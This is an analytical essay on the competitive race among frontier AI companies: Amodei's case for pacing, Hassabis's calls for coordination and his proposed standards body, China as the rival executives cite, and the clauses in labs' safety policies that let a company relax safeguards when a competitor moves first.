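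A lead could still be valuable if Anthropic used it for safety work at the most dangerous moment. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research. The pause could last only as long as the lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are now about level on Epoch AI's index, which gives little reason to expect a longer lead.

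## Demis Hassabis's calls for coordination

Amodei hoped to put competition between AI companies to good use, but Demis Hassabis would have preferred none. In DeepMind's early years, he wanted a single careful team of scientists to build AGI. In May 2026, he told an audience at Stanford that the companies, including Google, were stuck in a prisoner's dilemma.

### One team and no rivals

Hassabis's early plan was for a single team with no rivals, which would have had no reason to hurry. The fullest account is in *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "imagined convening a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" to create a safe superintelligence.

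The plan could work only if there was no second team. Hassabis had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they learned what the company intended to do. According to Mallaby, they then used this knowledge to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. Having only one team would have prevented a race, but it would also have left nobody to keep that team in check. In practice, the team would have been Hassabis's own, inside Google, which is what OpenAI's founders feared.

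Hassabis now describes a more open version. In the Stanford talk, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund. The best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years. In the meantime, the public would have benefited from specialised systems that the scientists could have built from parts of the work, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

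He also said that 10 or 15 years earlier he had been "very worried" about a race. This is his own recollection, but the biography supports it.

### From caution to "wartime"

Hassabis blames chatbots for the change. He had not expected AI to learn language so well from internet text alone, and once it did, companies had a product they could improve with engineering and money. Google helped make this possible. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he pointed out that the company had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and said such openness "makes progress go faster".

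A few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls that Hassabis also compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Within months of ChatGPT's success, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

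Hassabis refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. He told Mallaby that a pause by the signatories alone would achieve nothing and that nobody could monitor it. He added that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so many more people could build dangerous systems once it ended. He saw some hope in the existing race because it had only a few leaders, who all knew one another. His point about chips is a good one against a long pause, but his example was a ten-year moratorium, and the letter asked for only six months.

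By 2025 Hassabis was proposing international bodies modelled on CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Perrigo asked him that year what kept him up at night, he said it was cooperation, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers". His mention of companies stands out because Altman and Amodei were talking mostly about China at the time. He did not tell Perrigo what the companies should agree to do.

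### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Hassabis and Amodei discussed slowing down AI development in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. Amodei still thought that AI might match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade.

According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis raised the idea. He mentioned competition between the companies and then between countries, "US and China primarily". He said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace than we're currently ...", so that society could get this right, but added that this "would require some coordination".

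Amodei answered that he preferred Hassabis's timelines to his own, and later asked why they couldn't slow down to match them. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said, "Well, you could just slow down," Amodei replied that they could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the question would become one of "competition between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out".

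At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer. Hassabis said he would prefer that and called it "better for the world". She replied that "you guys could do something about that".

Amodei named China as the obstacle and treated the rivalry between American companies as the easy part. Hassabis named a lack of coordination, and he counted the companies among those who would have to coordinate. Amodei did not say how he and Hassabis would reach an agreement. A deal between them would have left out Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, any of whom could have taken advantage of it.

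Amodei and Hassabis both called racing dangerous. Amodei said something could go wrong "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails". Hassabis said that if people were racing each other, it would be much harder to make sure that "these systems that we produce" were safe. Both remarks are brief and conditional, but neither man exempted his own company.

### Whether he would support a pause

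Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis more directly that week whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, and added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Advocates of AI safety applauded Hassabis online, but the journalist Robert Wright was less impressed. According to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Wright called the statement "actually a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon.

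Wright is right that the answer committed Google to nothing, because Hassabis made the slowdown depend on a condition he himself thought was out of reach. "No use" also seems too strong. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone still achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would, although the model doesn't include the foreign competitors Hassabis worried would catch up.

Hassabis seemed more willing to welcome delays that nobody had chosen. Shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research were slowing AI that month, and he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A shortage slows every company that needs the same parts, so none of them has to trust the others to slow down.

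### The prisoner's dilemma

By May he was much blunter, telling the Stanford audience that there was a double race, between countries and between companies, and that the race between companies was "pretty life or death for them". He said it might be the most ferocious competition there had ever been, and that it felt "unbelievably intense being in the middle of it".

Hassabis then explained why nobody stopped. He said every lab leader wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but "a defector has some advantage". He called this "the classic problem with the race to the bottom dynamic" and said it had to change urgently. Two months before *Pacing the Frontier*, he was describing the race without reservation, identifying both the rivals and the danger. He included Google when he said "we're in a prisoners' dilemma".

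Hassabis suggested some form of government involvement. But AI changes every week, so a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly target the wrong thing, and leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of checks. He wanted regulation that could adapt quickly, probably with advice from the leading labs, and promised to say more later in the year.

### A standards body for frontier models

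On 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he wrote that "we are locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress was outpacing understanding. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokerage firms under federal supervision and is funded by them.

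The AI industry would provide most of the funding for Hassabis's proposed watchdog. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that most board members should be independent and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs.

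The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published it openly. The body would test these models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would update the tests about every three months at first. Eventually it would write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

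At first everything would be voluntary. Companies would share models "up to 30 days before release", and the body would encourage them to publish technical details, protect themselves against hackers, vet important staff and fund enough safety research. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, though Hassabis set no date for this.

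Hassabis wrote that companies would hand over their models "up to" 30 days before launch, so a company could presumably comply by doing so two days before. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the period as "at least 30 days".

### How his rivals responded

The plan got an unusually warm reception. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk, despite his old fears about Google, called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Kahn adds that even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body.

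Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent". According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, he wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Amodei had published a stricter proposal the month before, and Altman had outlined a third in the Financial Times. All three proposals would have outsiders test frontier models before release, but they differed on who should have the final say.

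| Proposal | Model for it | Who would be in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The regulator of American aviation | A federal agency | Blocking a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary review, which could become compulsory |
| Altman | The international nuclear agency | An American-led international forum | Certifying countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |

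Critics focused on FINRA's record. Kahn cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

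Hassabis's own remarks in May strengthen Bengio's objection. If defectors have an advantage, a voluntary test gives that advantage to any company that skips it. Hassabis expected prestige to help, since the tests would mark a company as one that mattered, but a company whose models already top the public leaderboards does not need that recognition.

### Testing and speed

The plan deals mainly with safety testing. Like Amodei's June proposal, it would do little to slow development between tests, and it would not stop companies from using an untested model in their own research. Kahn notes that it would also miss a model built for a government's own use, because nobody would need permission to sell it.

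Hassabis wrote that if the situation became serious enough, the regime could be tightened, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say what would count as serious enough, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that refused. Still, his concrete proposal included a joint slowdown two months before he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. In the remarks Axios quotes, Clark praised the proposed testing.

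### What Google did in the same months

Hassabis counts Google among the companies racing, and he has competed well. At Davos, minutes before he wished for a slower pace, he described bringing "intensity and focus" and a start-up mentality back to Google, which was getting used to putting its models into products "more and more quickly". In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby said the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched". Gemini 3 was one cause of OpenAI's "code red".

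A week after the July plan appeared, Google released three new Gemini models. It limited one of them, which finds and repairs security flaws, to governments and trusted partners. Google had also delayed its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the reason was weak results on coding tests. Google could evidently accept a delay of weeks when a product wasn't good enough, but there is no sign that it accepted one that summer to give safety researchers more time.

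When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the company would never use its technology for military purposes. By 2025, however, Google was selling AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised. He said the world had become more dangerous, and that comparable AI was now widely available anyway. The second reason comes from competition, since a company gives up less by dropping a restriction once others offer the same thing.

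### Influence from inside the race

The usual defence of Hassabis is that he could do nothing useful from outside. The newsletter post *The Infinity Man* quotes his biographer, Mallaby, who writes that after ChatGPT the alternative to rushing forward was to quit and "watch powerlessly from the side-lines". Hassabis's own proposals rest on a similar idea. He wants the leading labs to advise on the rules because they see the newest developments first, so a company that dropped out of the lead would lose some of its influence over them.

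The response to his plan gives this defence some support. Few people outside a frontier company could have briefed the White House and the heads of rival labs for months, then had the administration considering a similar body within a week of publication. But Google did not need to be in the lead. Its flagship model was late and it was trailing Anthropic in coding when Altman, Musk and Clark praised him. The response is therefore a much better reason to stay close enough to the frontier to be heard than to try to get there first.

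## China as the rival that executives name

When American AI companies addressed their own government in 2025, they usually described China as their competitor. They had real reasons to worry, and Amodei still cites China to explain how far American companies could slow down. But China's developers trail the leading American companies by months, while those companies are much closer to one another. Competition with China therefore doesn't fully explain why the American companies hurry.

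### What the companies told Washington

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) argued in The Wall Street Journal that his administration could secure "a historic advantage" for America and other free countries. Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, now chairs a think tank's China programme. After DeepSeek released R1 later that month, Amodei wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important". In a ChinaTalk interview that quotes this remark, he said that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. Most of Anthropic's close competitors were therefore American, but the policy he stressed after R1's release was export controls on China.

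The White House then asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The aim was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" without burdening companies unnecessarily, according to NITRD, the federal office that published the 10,068 responses.

OpenAI (2025) headed its response with a line from Trump's executive order about "global dominance". In the opening, quoted in Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, the company described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It warned that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) reports that OpenAI urged the government to consider banning Chinese models and to let AI companies rely on fair use, the rule that permits some copying of protected works. These measures might help America against China, but they would also rid OpenAI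 of a cheap competitor and protect its supply of training data.

Anthropic responded with the six-part plan that Amodei described at the Council on Foreign Relations. The plan included export controls and government testing of models. Google also responded. Just Security describes the submissions it compared, including those of all three companies, as advice on advancing American technological leadership without stifling innovation.

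The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025, "Winning the AI Race", began from the same premise. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style regulation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). The witnesses were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. They pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support to secure American dominance over China, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Nimitz Tech (2025), which summarises congressional hearings, calls competition with China a recurring theme. Altman also raised other subjects, and *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) begins with OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

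Anthropic's witnesses discussed China differently. In June 2025, Clark (2025) told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian nations would be "imbued with authoritarianism" and that America had to prevail. But he added that winning was not enough, because the technology itself carried risks. That December, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP close the gap.

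OpenAI cited China mainly as a reason for fewer rules at home, while Anthropic cited it as a reason for stricter rules on exports. Both treated China catching up as the danger. Neither based its argument on the danger of a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although OpenAI had warned of such a race in its Charter seven years earlier.

The government had chosen the subject, so these statements are weaker evidence of what executives believed. A company that wants something from an administration preoccupied with China will naturally explain how its request would help against China. A witness on 8 May who wanted to warn about competition between American companies would have had to question the title of the hearing. Amodei's article is better evidence because he published it before the White House had asked for anything.

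The judgement that executives rarely named competition among themselves rests on individual examples. Calculating a percentage would require a fixed sample of statements and a rule for classifying them. The 10,068 responses would be a convenient sample but a skewed one, because the government had asked how America could stay dominant.

### The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

Amodei has made the most careful argument from competition with China, and it supports a limited slowdown. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. "If we slow down by more than this amount," he warned, projects linked to the CCP "will pull ahead". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage to attack it.

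Amodei gave two reasons why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Chinese developers would run the same risk of losing control of AI that American companies were trying to avoid, so the world would be no safer if those companies stepped back. If Chinese developers kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Together these reasons answer the common objection that a country should not race towards a technology it might be unable to control.

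A simple calculation shows that, under his limit, a gentler slowdown lasts longer but delays American AI by the same total. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones would at full speed. If the Americans halve their speed, China draws level after 18 months, by which time American AI is nine months behind where it would have been. If they slow to three-quarters speed, China draws level after 36 months, and the total delay is again nine months.

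Nine months is less than Amodei wants. He wrote in the same essay that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. To get that much time without falling behind, America would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, and he proposed both.

Export controls are Amodei's main way to widen the lead. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also targeted unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one.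 If these measures work, they give American companies more time to be careful, which makes his support for both export controls and pacing more consistent than it first appears.

### The administration's objection

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, though Bessent drew a different lesson from it. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

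If losing the lead is the worst thing that can happen, a pause is too dangerous to consider and even a modest slowdown is hard to justify. Trump made the same point after the September statements: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, 2026). But Bessent's reasoning works only if America would control what it built, because a country that wins the race and then loses control of its AI has not gained the security it was racing for.

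Bessent has since partly acknowledged this risk. Axios reported on 16 September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on what he calls "super intelligence". They planned to exchange methods for testing models before release and to communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side committed to slowing down.

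### Three American companies and a Chinese follower

A hypothetical example with three American companies separates the two kinds of competition. Company A leads, and B is one month behind A, C two months and the best Chinese company nine months. The table shows how many months ahead of the Chinese company each American company would be if A delayed its work by three months, either alone or together with B and C.

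| American company | Lead today | If A alone delays three months | If all three delay three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| B | 8 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| C | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |

If A slows down alone, America's lead over China shrinks by only one month, because B is then in front. But A drops from first to last among the American companies and may lose customers, staff and investors to B and C.

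If all three companies slow down, the gaps between them stay the same and A remains first, but America's lead over China falls to six months. China is therefore a reason to limit a joint slowdown, but a poor reason for one company to refuse to slow down alone. At Davos, when Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei answered by talking about geopolitical adversaries. In this example, his answer would explain why the whole industry could not stop for a year, but the obstacle to Anthropic slowing down for three months would be OpenAI.

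The example depends on the American companies being close together, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now about level. If B and C were eight months behind A, A would account for almost all of the national lead, and its choice would matter a great deal.

The companies' behaviour also fits domestic competition better than competition with China. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and a competitor who is months behind would not require such a fast response. Amodei called a delay of several days to Claude 3.7 "painful", though a few days could hardly have changed the balance between America and China.

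Fear of falling behind China can keep the domestic race going even when it is not the direct reason for a particular release, because it makes a common rule harder to get. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that pacing would require companies to agree on a standard and on how to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination and write the agreement into law, so that no company could defect. Leicht says Trump has indicated he is not interested. Without such a rule, each company would have to give up its own place in the race to slow down.

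A joint delay of three months also uses up part of a country's lead. That leaves less for an emergency, and the time may be more useful later, when AI is more powerful. An executive could accept the whole example and still want to save the lead for the most dangerous stage. But this is an argument about when to slow down, and it requires some confidence that the companies will recognise that stage and agree to stop competing when they reach it.

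### How much of the lead is real

Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more", while Ahmed's nine months is an upper estimate of how far they may fall behind. The lead also depends on what one measures. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The gap in that skill was at most about eight months counted from when Anthropic first had such a model, and about four counted from its wider release.

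A careful government would plan around a low estimate of the country's lead. If the Chinese company in the example were only four months behind A, a joint delay of three months would leave A just one month ahead and put C a month behind the Chinese company. The companies could still delay together by a month or so, and if A slowed down alone, the country's lead would still shrink by only one month.

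Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. He argues that a leaderboard matters less than whether one side can do something the other cannot counter, such as launch a cyberattack on the other's weapons. Amodei does not explain how a lead of a few months on a model would become military domination. If AI soon starts to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes a large one, Bauschard's point loses some of its force, but so does the assumption that the winner stays in control.

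Theft and copying could make the American lead much smaller than it looks. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Bessent also told Congress that Chinese companies distil closed American models (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, that China could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it.

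This is a serious objection both to relying on a nine-month lead and to racing. If a Chinese company can always get within two months of the best American model by copying, going faster does not lengthen the American lead, and slowing down slows the copier too. The danger in slowing down is the progress the Chinese company could make by itself. Parrack thinks a slower pace would help by giving American companies time to protect their models against spies, which he says they are not on course to do.

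America's lead in computing power is larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one over China, and a leading American company's lead over its Chinese counterpart at roughly 3.5 to one. He estimates that the company-level lead might make American research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American companies could then slow to a little over half speed and still advance as fast as their Chinese counterparts, so Amodei's limit would be too strict. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power. America's is divided among companies whose rivalry makes the national advantage harder to use.

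Export controls may not preserve America's advantage in computing power. Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI leadership cites an analysis that puts Huawei, China's main chip designer, at only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity that year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper attributes Chinese labs' ability to stay close anyway partly to smuggled chips and rented time in foreign data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects American policy to fall somewhere between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls. Companies that planned a long slowdown on the assumption of strict enforcement could lose their lead halfway through.

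### What China wants, and who gains from the controls

Brookings also says Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. That would weaken the case for hurrying to reach AGI before China. It would do little to ease concerns about weapons, since Brookings adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and policymakers could change their goal if an American company came close to AGI.

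China's government rejected Amodei's plan. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and Shultz similarly calls distillation a commercial concern. They have a point, because the measures Amodei recommends for national security would also protect his company from cheaper competitors. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell AI.

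Singer thinks China could drop its refusal if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Any agreement would need a way to check compliance, and he says the science of verification is still at an early stage.

In November Amodei again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it, which would still require the American companies to stop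 racing one another.

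## Safety policies that bend when a competitor moves first

While OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about China in the spring of 2025, both had safety policies that dealt with careless competitors from any country. Each policy contained a competitor clause, which lets a company relax or reconsider a safeguard because of what a rival has done. A company that includes such a clause admits that its rivals could change how it behaves, since it would not need the clause otherwise.

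### OpenAI's four conditions

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the rules cover three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI improving itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards even during development.

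If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

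The fourth condition requires more protective safeguards but doesn't specify what they are compared with. Presumably OpenAI means the rival's safeguards, which is a low bar if the rival has none. The third condition is stricter, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself. A group of its safety leaders reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the clause had drawn criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

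OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It contains no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level without further safeguards that reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI also says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company has not given up the option that the competitor clause in that framework gives it.

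### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a broader reservation. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Google could therefore use the reservation if other developers had never adopted similar safeguards, without waiting for a rival to lapse.

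Meta's framework from the same month could produce a similar result, because it reserved its strictest response, halting development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model arguably no longer meets that condition.

Other companies have avoided this problem by measuring a model's danger against what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI's framework for regulators compares the help a model gives to novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. So a competitor's release of a more dangerous model doesn't lower the measured risk of a company's own model.

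### Anthropic's promise and its footnote

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop offering or training models in certain circumstances, whatever its rivals did. Under its May 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the risk was theft. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic thought these restrictions would rarely be necessary.

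A footnote to the section on policy changes contained an exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the company's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

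The old promise therefore always depended partly on what rivals did. But the exception applied only if a rival was already dangerous or about to be, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could not use it by themselves, because Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

### What changed in February 2026

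Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, starts from a case previously treated as an exception, in which competitors proceed without strong safeguards. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on without such safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

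Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that with AI advancing so quickly, the company saw little point in binding itself alone while "competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for trouble, test its models for dangerous goals and run ambitious security projects. The standard it recommends for the industry is much harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a hostile state nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to help cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting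 this standard unilaterally, so its commitment depends on what its rivals do.

An appendix lists those conditions. Two of them oblige Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that dramatically speeds up AI research:

- If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
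- If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their level of safety.

Under a third provision, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it is no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor, though Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

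The first condition covers a company with no close rival, and the second is a slowdown that depends on all competitors being able to show that their models are safe. Neither covers a close rival that is careless or whose safety Anthropic cannot judge. The second also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe, the chance that all of them can is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

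Anthropic added some safeguards against overusing the argument that rivals pose the danger anyway. If it thinks the industry's risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve. OpenAI's clause requires less explanation and no outside approval.

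According to the appendix, such commitments may help avoid "an inadvertent 'race to the bottom' on safety". Judged by the five questions, this document names the race seven months before Amodei's September essay. It identifies other developers as the rivals and their competition as a danger, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's own safeguards may give way. Kaplan came close to naming the race, but he cited competitors as a reason not to make a promise and did not call the competition dangerous.

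### The clauses side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, has been in force since 8 July and keeps the same three provisions. An April update added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a change the company described as mostly a clarification. The list of changes since February includes none to the rules on citing rivals.

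| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival must do | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Nothing; Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are demonstrably safe |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its own safety group | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive and the policy's officer; also the board and the trust if the argument about rivals plays a major role |
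| What the company must publish | That it is making an adjustment | The new policy and an acknowledgement of the overall risk | A risk report, with a comparison of rivals if it relies on one |
| What floor remains | "More protective" safeguards and no meaningful rise in overall risk | None stated | The plans that do not depend on rivals, including existing protections against biological weapons |

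The policies also have opposite defaults when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic promises to delay only if there is strong or clear evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to proceed. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement.

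### How one lapse spreads

Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models, each with a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests about biological weapons. A then releases a new version whose filter stops only 50%. B and C both follow OpenAI's clause.

B confirms the lapse, announces an adjustment and lowers its own filter to 80%, still well above A's. C could already have cited A, but now it can also cite B, a respected competitor, and it lowers its filter to 80% too. Neither has broken its policy, provided each can argue that its change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each could later drop to 60% and still be more protective than A.

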